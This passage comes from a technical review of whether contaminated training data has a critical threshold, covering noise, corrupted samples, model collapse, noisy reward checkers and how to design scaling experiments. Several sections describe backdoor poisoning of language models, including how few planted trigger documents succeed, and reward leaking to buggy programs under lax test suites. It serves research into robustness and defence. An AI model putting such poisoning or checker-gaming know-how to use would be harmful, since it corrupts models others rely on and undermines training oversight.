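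Noise at 5% raised the loss on clean text by about 0.2%, and noise at 20% raised it by about 1%. Even at 20%, the loss kept falling during training. The damage rose about fivefold between the two noise levels, which corresponds to an exponent near 1.2. If it were proportional to ε², it would have risen 16-fold. However, both loss increases are rounded, and two points cannot confirm a power law. The gap was smaller between models that had trained for the same number of steps on clean data, so part of the damage came from noise taking the place of clean text.

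They attribute the small effect to random text being easy to recognise. A string of random tokens almost never begins like a normal sentence, so the model can learn to predict differently after noise than after normal text. The noise does harm only to the extent that learning it interferes with learning normal text. Under this assumption, they prove that noise below a certain share of the data does not change which model is best for the mixture. This share is a kind of threshold, but it depends on a constant that they only bound, and the trained models were already slightly worse at 5% noise.

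The poisoned dialogues of Halder and colleagues are just as recognisable, since each contains the repeated character. A false statement in an otherwise normal article has no such marker, so results from either experiment may underestimate the harm from ordinary errors.

The damage also depended on what Ru and colleagues measured. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the noisy models had a lower loss than the clean one. When they used the models' internal features to classify text, the average accuracy over four tasks was 71.2% for the clean model, 71.3% at 1% noise, 71.1% at 5% and 71.3% at 20%. In another run, they drew the 5% noise from a narrow part of the vocabulary, which made it easier to learn. This noise raised the clean loss less than ordinary random tokens did, as their theory predicted, but classification accuracy fell to 69.8%.

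### Corrupted samples as missing data

Subramanyam and colleagues fitted a formula for the whole range from clean data to 50% corrupted samples. They define quality Q as the share of samples they left intact, so ε = 1 − Q counts samples in which they had corrupted half of the tokens. Their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E.

For language modelling, they trained a small eight-layer model on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, with three runs for each combination, which makes 63 runs. They did the same for English–German translation with a model of about 133 million parameters. The fit for language modelling gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. These values imply the following increases in loss over clean data:

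| Training tokens | 10% of samples corrupted | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.042 | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| 1 billion | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.126 |
| 10 billion | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.051 |

The bottom-right value is 1.4% of the clean loss. About a quarter of the tokens are random in that case, so this value is consistent with the 1% that Ru and colleagues found with 20% noise.

The amount of data enters the formula as D^β, so a corpus of D tokens with quality Q gives the same loss as a clean corpus of DQ^(γ/β) tokens. Robustness therefore depends on γ/β, although Subramanyam and colleagues interpret a γ below 1 as a sign of robustness because the effective amount of data falls more slowly than its quality. For language modelling γ/β is 1.01, so a corpus in which half of the samples are corrupted is equivalent to almost exactly half as much clean text, as if the corrupted samples had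 been deleted. For translation the ratio is 0.69, so a half-corrupted corpus is equivalent to a clean one 62% of its size, which means the corrupted sentence pairs kept some of their value.

If contamination only wastes data, a model does not fail completely until no clean data are left, so the critical fraction is 1. The majority vote may explain why random tokens behave like wasted data. Its threshold rises as errors spread over more wrong answers, reaching 99.998% with about 50,000 possible wrong tokens.

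However, the formula could not have revealed a threshold below 1, whatever the data. The classical discount for noisy yes/no labels, (1 − 2η)², falls to zero at η = ½. Subramanyam and colleagues approximate it by Q², with Q = 1 − η, which stays above zero until η = 1. At η = 0.45 the classical value is 0.01 and the approximation gives 0.30. The measured increases in loss are better evidence for a smooth response, because they lie close to straight lines when plotted against Q^(−γ) − 1 at all three data sizes. A hundred times more data made the damage about six times smaller at every level of corruption, without making the curve steeper in relative terms.

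### A threshold in fine-tuning

Ouyang and colleagues do report a threshold for GPT-4o, at 50% correct answers. Their ε is the share of incorrect answers in the fine-tuning data, some obviously wrong and others subtly wrong. They fine-tuned the model on each of five mixtures with three seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices). Another language model then graded the fine-tuned models on about 100 questions per subject. The table gives the percentage of answers that it graded as dangerous or harmful. For code, the percentage also includes poor answers.

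| Incorrect training answers | Finance, obvious errors | Health, obvious errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Code, obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 71 | 87 | 76 | 49 |
| 75% | 51 | 51 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The curves bend, but not at 50%. The rate of dangerous answers reaches half its maximum at about 66% incorrect data in finance and health, and in law at 77% for obvious errors and 81% for subtle ones, based on interpolation between the tested levels. Ouyang and colleagues estimated their threshold from levels 15 to 25 percentage points apart, so they could not have located it precisely even if one exists.

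Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 96–100% of the questions. Unlike the pretraining studies, the experiment therefore measures how much incorrect data it takes to override knowledge that a model already has. That amount could differ for a model that has to learn the facts from the contaminated data.

### Thresholds in repeated training on generated text

Another reported threshold concerns model collapse. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, describes the spread of machine-generated text with the equations that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. Contaminated collections of text "infect" the models that train on them, and these models contaminate further collections. Filtering and retraining bring about recovery. The equations have a sharp threshold. Contamination dies out if

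R₀ = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. Here β_D and β_M are the rates at which collections and models become contaminated, γ_D and γ_M are the rates at which people clean or retrain them, and μ_D and μ_M are the rates at which they go out of use. With rough estimates of these rates, Wang obtains R₀ = 2.62, and 1.10 and 6.63 in more optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

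This threshold compares rates of spread and removal, so it is not a critical fraction, the share of generated text that a model can tolerate. Wang assumes such a share from the start, by counting a collection as infected once its generated content exceeds a level that measurably harms the models trained on it.

Wang also ran experiments with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In each generation, Wang mixed text generated by the previous model with fresh real text and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the mixture. Here ε is the share of generated samples in the mixture. For encyclopedia articles, Wang tested five values of ε with three seeds each. The table shows the increase in perplexity over a control chain trained only on real text, whose perplexity stayed at about 33.5.

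| Generated share | After one generation | After seven generations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 3.68 | 5.08 |
| 100% | 15.49 | 93.45 |

A similar experiment on Shakespeare, with only three levels, gave an increase of 4.0 at 50% and 187.1 at 100%.

The large gap between 75% and 100% may arise because any regular supply of real text keeps the damage from growing without limit. Suppose each generation adds a fixed amount of damage, b, and inherits a fraction r of the previous generation's damage. The total then settles at b/(1 − r) if r is below 1, and grows without limit if r equals 1. At shares up to 75%, the first generation accounts for 72–86% of the damage after seven generations, which is consistent with a total that is settling. At 100%, it accounts for only 17%. If this explanation is right, the critical fraction would be at or near 1.

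Wang does not claim to have found a sharp threshold in the experiments, and the data do not show whether one exists. Wang's statistical comparison favours slow continuing growth over a plateau at every contamination level tested above zero, and a critical fraction could lie anywhere between 75% and 100%, where there are no measurements.

### What the experiments could have detected

| Study | What ε counts | Model sizes | Contaminated levels | Runs per setting | Threshold |
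|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues | Poisoned tokens | 5 | A series of rates for each of two poisons | 1 | None seen |
| Ru and colleagues | Random token sequences | 1 | 3 (1–20%) | 1 | None seen |
| Subramanyam and colleagues | Samples with half their tokens corrupted | 1 per task, with 3 data sizes | 6 (10–50%) | 3 | None seen |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Incorrect answers | 1 | 5 (10–90%) | 3 | Read off a coarse grid |
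| Wang | Generated samples | 1 | 4 (25–100%) for articles, 2 for Shakespeare | 3 | Derived from equations, not measured |

The experiments that varied model or data set size used contamination that was easy to recognise or scattered over many wrong tokens. Any threshold for such contamination would probably be very high. The experiments that went above 50% contamination used only one model size each. None of these experiments tested several sizes on consistent, plausible errors at closely spaced levels around 50%, where a majority voter would fail.

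Most of the pretraining results also rely on average loss, which can hide sharp changes in what a model knows. Suppose a model learns many yes/no facts by taking a majority vote over unlimited copies of each one. Errors are more common for some facts than others, so each fact's flip rate is ε multiplied by a number spread evenly between 0 and 2. The model switches abruptly from right to wrong on a fact when that fact's flip rate passes one half. The share of facts it gets wrong is zero up to ε = 25%, then 17% at ε = 30%, 38% at 40% and 50% at 50%. This average rises gradually, and more data would not make it steeper, even though each fact has a sharp threshold.

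## Choosing what to vary, what to measure and what counts as size

Anyone looking for a critical fraction must choose a control variable, an order parameter and a size variable. A poor choice can make a threshold appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

### The share or the number of planted documents

For some planted documents, the right control variable is their number, not the contamination fraction ε. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training data to teach each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of text. They used three seeds for each of the 24 combinations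 of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents, which gave 72 models.

To measure success, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. With 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training. The limit therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents for all four models. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so these numbers correspond to the following shares of the training tokens:

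| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

The share that failed in the smallest model is almost nine times the share that succeeded in the largest, so the critical fraction shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows.

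Finite-size scaling might not reveal the mistake. If success depends only on the number of planted documents, εM, then curves from all sizes coincide when plotted against εM. This is the general scaling form with ε_c = 0 and ν = 1, so a fit could show an excellent data collapse. Such a fit would mean that no fixed share is tolerable in a large enough corpus.

The number matters more than the share here, probably because the trigger is rare in ordinary text, so extra clean documents provide almost no evidence against the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets any dilution. In the majority vote, by contrast, every correct copy counts against the wrong ones. An ordinary false statement is more like the vote, but the relevant share is among documents on the same subject. If only one document in a million mentions a fact, wrong documents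 can outnumber the right ones while making up about 0.0001% of the corpus.

The number also varies somewhat between models. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, the trigger takes effect after about 150 to 250 planted documents in the smallest model and after about 100 to 125 in the two largest. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for even larger models or for more complex behaviours.

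The training recipe changes the number of planted examples an attack needs much more than the amount of training data does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundred times more data requires about 17% more planted examples, although they warn that other formulas could fit as well. But when they raised the learning rate sixteenfold on sets of 1,000 examples, the number needed fell from 90 to 20.

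They also continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied how densely they packed planted examples into each batch, the group of examples used for one parameter update. The attack needed more planted examples in total when they were packed more densely. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data. If so, the number of contaminated updates would be a better control variable than the share or number of contaminated documents.

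### Two error rates in one reward

In reinforcement learning with a checker, an experimenter can also choose the wrong control variable by varying only the false-positive rate (FPR), the probability that the checker accepts an incorrect answer. The equations of Rad and colleagues show that the result also depends on the true-positive rate (TPR), the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer.

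Let p be the probability that the model writes an incorrect answer, and let the reward be 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The average reward is then

TPR(1 − p) + FPR p.

The training algorithm samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation σ. A correct answer therefore has an expected score of p(TPR − FPR)/σ, and an incorrect one has −(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/σ. The difference between them is J/σ, where J is TPR − FPR, as before. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so p changes at a rate proportional to

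−[p(1 − p)]² J/σ.

One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the model has to produce both kinds of answer to learn from the contrast. The other arises because a probability near 0 or 1 responds weakly to changes in the parameters. Both factors and σ are positive, so whether incorrect answers become rarer or more common depends only on the sign of J, which changes where TPR = FPR.

The false-negative rate (FNR), the probability of rejecting a correct answer, is 1 − TPR. Learning therefore requires an FPR below 1 − FNR. A checker that rejects 10% of correct answers can accept almost 90% of incorrect ones before learning stops, but one that rejects half of the correct answers can accept only half of the incorrect ones.

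In their experiment on Python tasks, Rad and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 13% of the validation problems at the first attempt before training. They trained it for 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem at each step, and flipped the checker's verdicts at chosen rates. They repeated each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in percentage points |
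|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved when the checker accepted 70% of incorrect answers but lost almost all its ability when the checker accepted 60%, because the false-negative rates also differed. The false-positive rate alone therefore can't explain these results. Ranking the settings by J does put the results in order, although the two settings with J = 0.3 gave somewhat different accuracies.

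The threshold also depends on whether training includes a KL penalty, an optional term that many developers add to discourage the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues switched it off for the experiment. With any such penalty, the equations have a single stable value of p between 0 and 1, and this value changes smoothly as J passes through zero. The threshold then becomes a crossover, because longer training can no longer sharpen the transition indefinitely.

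*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on noisy checkers, derives the same dependence on J by assuming that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but real errors are less uniform. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that accept too many faulty programs but still have a positive J. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training, as the theory predicts. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. The average J can therefore look safe even when the checker gives little useful information on some tasks.

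### Where the wrong labels go

The flip rate η has a similar weakness when there are more than two labels, because the limit then depends on how the errors scatter, as it does with the voting learner. With K classes, the limit is 1 − 1/K if the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, but only ½ if they all go to the same wrong class.

Most real errors fall between these extremes, because people and programs confuse similar things. Let s be the share of the errors that go to the most common wrong class. The right label then has frequency 1 − η and its strongest rival has frequency sη, which gives

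η_c = 1/(1 + s).

With a thousand classes, sending half of the errors to one similar class lowers the limit from 99.9% to 67%. A flip rate of 70% would then cause failure, although it would be harmless with evenly spread errors and enough data. An experimenter who increases η should therefore keep s fixed, or the threshold will move during the experiment.

The reported limit also depends on how random labels are defined. Some programs replace a share r of the labels with labels drawn at random from all K classes, so some replacements are correct by chance. The share of labels that are wrong is then r(1 − 1/K), and the correct label remains the most common until r reaches 100%. With two classes, a limit of 100% random labels is therefore the same as a limit of 50% wrong labels.

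### Replacing clean data or adding to it

An experimenter can raise ε by replacing clean examples with contaminated ones or by adding contaminated examples to a fixed clean set. The two methods can give different critical fractions even for the same learner and kind of contamination.

The search for a hidden direction shows how large the difference can be. With θ = 2 and n = 4d, the critical fraction was 0.75 when noise replaced clean samples. If the experimenter instead adds noise to 4d clean samples, the number of clean samples n_clean stays fixed and the total n grows to n_clean/(1 − ε). Substituting this total into the condition for success, (1 − ε)θ > √(d/n), and squaring both sides gives

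ε_c = 1 − d/(n_clean θ²) = 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94.

In the replacement experiment, the learner fails when it has d clean samples and 3d noisy ones. In the addition experiment, it fails only when 60d noisy samples are added to the original 4d clean ones.

Replacing clean samples with contaminated ones both removes information and adds noise. A third experiment can separate these effects by deleting clean samples without replacing them. In this model, the learner then fails only after losing 94% of its samples, when d/4 remain. The d clean samples left at the replacement threshold would therefore be more than enough on their own, so the learner fails there because of the added noise.

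Replacement suits a developer who has a fixed training budget and wants to know how clean the data must be. Addition suits a developer who already has a clean corpus and is considering whether to include a doubtful source. But adding data usually also means training a language model for more steps, so a fair comparison needs a clean run with the same number of extra steps.

The majority vote has no such difference, since its limit is one half whether the wrong copies replaced right ones or joined them.

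### Jumps that depend on the measure

Researchers have long disputed the choice of order parameter in studies of emergent abilities, which are abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that researchers often create the sudden jump in ability by scoring answers harshly. Suppose a task requires L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The probability of a perfect answer is then q^L. If q rises gradually, q^L can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply.

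The same formula can create an apparent limit on contamination. As an invented example, suppose that each token is right with probability 1 − ε. The table shows the percentage of perfect answers:

| Contamination ε | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 95 | 82 | 37 |
| 5% | 95 | 77 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 90 | 59 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 80 | 33 | 1.2 | below 0.001 |

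With 20-token answers, the model seems to fail at around 5% contamination, although it doesn't change abruptly there. Comparing model sizes on the same test exposes this kind of false jump. A fixed formula such as q^20 can make every curve steeper, but the curves can't keep sharpening without limit as models grow unless q itself sharpens. If the experimenter gives larger models longer problems, however, the curves do sharpen, and they collapse when plotted against εL, because the answer length L has replaced model size as the size variable.

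Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the models multiplied two-digit numbers or added four-digit numbers, the share of perfect answers rose abruptly with model size for answers four or five digits long. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or changed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two harsh measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

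Small test sets also contributed. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on 90% of tests with 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

A smooth measure can be a poor choice for other reasons. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling test, token edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with the share of perfect answers. It would therefore be of little help in predicting when a model will stop unscrambling words correctly.

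Some smooth measures also miss a real threshold. In a model that matches the frequencies in its data, the probability of the correct answer falls linearly as η rises, while the most probable answer switches abruptly from right to wrong. A useful compromise is to record the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the most probable wrong answer, which is continuous and equals zero where the model's most probable answer switches.

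Results also depend on when in training the experimenter measures the model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the highest score each model reached during reinforcement learning with a noisy checker. This peak fell only from 0.89 to 0.78 as both of the checker's error rates rose from 5% to 50%, mostly in runs with a single seed. But a peak score can hardly show a model getting worse during training. In Rad and colleagues' experiment with J = −0.1, accuracy fell from 13% to almost zero, but the peak would still have been at least 13%.

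### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Later work found jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exams using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve when the model's training loss fell below about the same value. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

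Most of these studies plot performance against model size or training progress. A jump on such a plot does not establish a threshold in the finite-size sense, because size is already the control variable and there may be no other size variable to test whether the jump sharpens as size increases. Experiments that vary the mixture of training data are closer to the contamination problem. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies with a large amount of web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with both the mixing ratio and model size, and both transitions appeared in the validation loss.

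Averages over training runs can also mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values. They then trained the model on mixtures of news and multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25%, the level of random guessing, or higher. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy.

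With outcomes like these, the average describes almost none of the runs. The share of runs that succeed is a better order parameter than the average, but estimating it takes many seeds. If 40% of runs succeed, three seeds will all fail 22% of the time and all succeed 6% of the time, so random variation alone can look like a jump between neighbouring values of ε. Zhao and colleagues found that the share can change gradually with model size even when the most common outcome switches abruptly from failure to success. If there is a true threshold in ε, the share must change over a narrower and narrower range of ε as systems grow.

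The loss on general text would not have shown the split, because the distribution of training loss across the same 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. Clean validation loss takes little compute to measure, is precise and is easy to compare between models, but it can also fail to show a split like this.

Internal measures can show what has changed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. They tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token in tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. This continuous measure stayed low for much of training, then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

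The jump coincided with a change in attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. To test whether the heads caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. An experimenter could therefore use the formation of these patterns as an order parameter, and check whether contamination prevents it or only delays it.

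Such measures still need to be checked against behaviour. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues for continuous internal measures over accuracy thresholds, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that internal mechanisms and outward behaviour can change in different patterns. For example, a sharp change in attention would not show that a model had stopped giving correct answers.

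### What grows from one system to the next

The size variable should be the quantity whose growth averages out chance. In the majority vote this is the number of copies of each fact, which need not grow with the corpus. Suppose a corpus grows a hundredfold by covering a hundred times as many facts, still with 100 copies of each. At a flip rate of 0.45, the learner still gets 16% of the facts wrong. Someone plotting error against corpus size would infer a crossover, even though a threshold would appear if the number of copies grew.

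For language models, size usually means the number of parameters or the number of training tokens. Researchers often increase both together, so it is impossible to tell which one matters. Souly and colleagues helped to separate them by also training models on half and twice the usual amount of data. Among models with the same number of parameters, the amount of clean text had little effect on the attack.

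How the two grow relative to each other matters as well. For the hidden direction, the threshold stays fixed only if n/d does. The table shows how far it can drift if the dimension d plays the part of model size, with θ = 2 and noise replacing clean samples:

| Dimensions d | n fixed at 4,000 | n = 4d | n = d²/250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

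All three series start from the same system. As systems get larger, they seem to lose their tolerance for noise if the amount of data is fixed, and to approach complete tolerance if the data grows as d².

As with the square grid, the exponent ν depends on how size is defined. If developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, training computation grows roughly as the square of the number of parameters. Curves that give ν = 2 when size is measured in parameters then give ν = 4 when it is measured in computation, though the estimated ε_c should be the same.

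The number of parameters combines several quantities, including depth and width, which can affect learning differently. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count from one number to another and tested them on sequences up to twice as long as those in training. Single-layer models always failed, however wide they were. In four-layer models, extra width reduced average accuracy over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving. Adding layers at fixed width did not cause this dip. Baherwani and colleagues found that more attention heads helped their models learn artificial tasks, while larger heads brought little benefit beyond a minimum size. A series of models that adds layers at one step and width at the next may therefore produce curves that do not cross at one point.

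An experimenter can also use the size of the task, such as the number of elements in a finite group whose arithmetic the network learns. But larger tasks are usually harder. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, each output digit depended on a fixed subset of the input digits. By the time the input had 32 digits, their models no longer learned rules that used a medium-sized subset, even though the data contained no errors. If an experimenter enlarged such a task without increasing the training, the critical fraction would fall to zero because the models could not learn the task even from clean data.

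## Designing the small training runs

Curves of performance against ε can differ between model sizes for reasons unrelated to a threshold, such as a better learning rate or luckier seeds at one size. The following protocol is meant to remove such differences.

1. Build a scaling ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size that all follow one recipe, and confirm that every size succeeds on clean data.
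2. Compare the training curves of the clean runs to check that the recipe works equally well at every size.
3. Run a coarse sweep at two small sizes, with contamination levels from zero to nearly 100%.
4. Run a dense sweep at more sizes, with closely spaced levels where the coarse curves are steepest.
5. At each level of both sweeps, tune the training settings, then repeat the best ones with new seeds.
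6. Fit the threshold, write down the predicted curves for the largest sizes, and only then train those sizes.

### How many sizes, and how far apart

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a series of increasingly large language models to study how loss falls with size. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size quadruples the compute needed to train it.

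| Parameters (nominal) | Width | Layers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 64 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 million | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| 17 million | 256 | 4 | 16 |
| 34 million | 384 | 6 | 64 |
| 67 million | 512 | 10 | 256 |
| 134 million | 768 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 268 million | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 |

On this scale, training a model with a billion parameters takes 65,536 units of compute. The ladder of model sizes is not perfectly regular, because going from 8 to 17 million parameters doubles the width without adding a layer. An odd crossing between the curves for those two sizes would therefore not mean much.

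Two model sizes give one crossing. A third shows whether the crossing moves as size increases, and a fourth shows whether that movement is shrinking. A fifth is a sensible precaution in case the smallest has to be left out. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, leaves the three smallest of its eight model sizes out of its fits.

The range of sizes matters as much as their number. Halving the width of a transition requires a model 2^ν times as large. Seidler and Abel measured a ν of about 3.7 in image classifiers. At that value, a fourfold range of sizes would narrow the transition by only 31%, which is easy to miss in noisy data, while a 16-fold range would narrow it by about half.

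Lourie and colleagues recommend a few well-separated model sizes over many similar ones. If each size is double the last, the experimenter can still get well-separated pairs by comparing sizes a factor of four apart. The five sizes from 4 million to 67 million give three such pairs: 4 with 17, 8 with 34, and 17 with 67.

Every model size should have the same number of training tokens per parameter, because the critical fraction of contaminated data can depend on that ratio. The result then applies only to that ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) makes the related point that runs at a single ratio cannot separate the effects of model size and amount of training data in a formula for the loss.

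Adding a second ratio need not double the compute. Lourie and colleagues train each model at a constant learning rate, save a copy after each eighth of the run, and train each copy for 25% longer while lowering the learning rate almost to zero. This gives results for eight amounts of data with about 2.1 times the compute of the main run, instead of the 5.6 times that eight separate runs would need. They discard the results from the two shortest runs, which fit their formula poorly.

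### The two sweeps

The coarse sweep should cover the full range of ε, because the response may not rise steadily. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning two models on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples and measuring how often each adopted a persona linked to the poison. In both models the rate was highest at intermediate fractions of poison. The rate averaged at most 4.9% with no poison and with 60% poison or more, so a sweep that tested only 0%, 60% and 80% would have missed the effect.

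The same work also controlled for the number of training steps. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, one model adopted the persona 77.3% of the time. With only 100 poisoned examples but the same total number of examples and training steps, the rate was 7.7%, so the extra steps that come with a larger training set were not enough on their own to produce the higher rate.

After the coarse sweep, most of the runs should go near the transition, where they are most informative because different values of ε_c would give different results. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of runs for formulas that predict loss. Its method keeps several plausible fits to the data so far, and picks the next run by how much that run should reduce the uncertainty at large scale, relative to the compute it needs. Across eight kinds of scaling problem, the method often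 came close to the accuracy of a fit to all the available runs while using about 10% of the compute. It needs the right family of formulas, so it cannot replace the coarse sweep.

The dense levels should be closer together for larger models. If the transition spans 20 percentage points at 4 million parameters and ν = 3, it spans 8 points at 67 million and 5 at 268 million. With levels 2.5 points apart, about eight would fall within the smallest model's transition but only two within the largest's.

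### How many seeds

The number of seeds needed depends on the order parameter. Suppose it is the share of runs that succeed, and that this share falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over 20 percentage points of ε in the smaller of two models. With 20 seeds for each model, a share near one half has a standard error of 0.11. If the larger model has four times as many parameters and ν = 2, its curve is twice as steep, and comparing the models at a single contamination level locates the point where their curves cross with a standard error of about 4 points. With five seeds, the error is 8 points. If the larger model is only twice the size, the curves have more similar slopes, and the error is almost 10 points even with 20 seeds. Combining measurements at several contamination levels reduces all of these errors.

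Fewer seeds are enough for a continuous measure whose values do not split into successes and failures. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) averages five runs per model. It also cites a finding by Choshen and colleagues that several small models can give a better estimate than one large model, because results vary between seeds.

Each seed should change which examples are contaminated, as well as the initial weights and the order of the data. Otherwise every run shares one random draw of contaminated examples, and the spread between seeds understates the uncertainty.

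### Why each contamination level needs its own tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, and the batch size. The best settings depend on the data, so using the same ones at every contamination level may not give the fairest comparison.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, model the loss late in training as the sum of two parts. One is the loss that training would reach without random noise in its updates. The other is ηV/4, where η now stands for the learning rate and V for the variance of the gradient. Suppose, for simplicity, that noiseless training for T steps leaves an avoidable loss of A/(ηT). The total avoidable loss is then

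A/(ηT) + ηV/4,

which is smallest at η = 2√(A/(TV)), where it equals √(AV/T).

Random errors in the data make the gradient noisier. If they quadruple V, the best learning rate halves, and the avoidable loss at that rate is twice its clean value. Keeping the clean run's learning rate raises the avoidable loss to 2.5 times its clean value, 25% more than with tuning. If V rises 16-fold, the avoidable loss is 8.5 times its clean value without tuning and 4 times with it. Reusing the clean run's learning rate can therefore exaggerate the harm from contamination and make the estimated threshold too low.

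This bias probably changes with model size. Lourie and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random and found that 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor settings would therefore hurt the small models most, and the apparent threshold could rise with model size even if the true threshold stayed fixed.

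Small models also need a more thorough hyperparameter search than they usually get. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 hyperparameter combinations per model size, the loss showed no regular trend with size, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. The trend was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate with 256. Larger models need fewer trials because their loss depends on fewer independent directions in hyperparameter space.

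The experimenter should run the same number of trials at every contamination level, pick the combination with the lowest loss on clean held-out data, and retrain it with new seeds, since the best score out of 256 is partly luck. Clean loss is not enough for comparing levels, because a change in the data can alter which abilities go with a given loss. Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model for this reason, so the experimenter should also measure the order parameter directly in each run.

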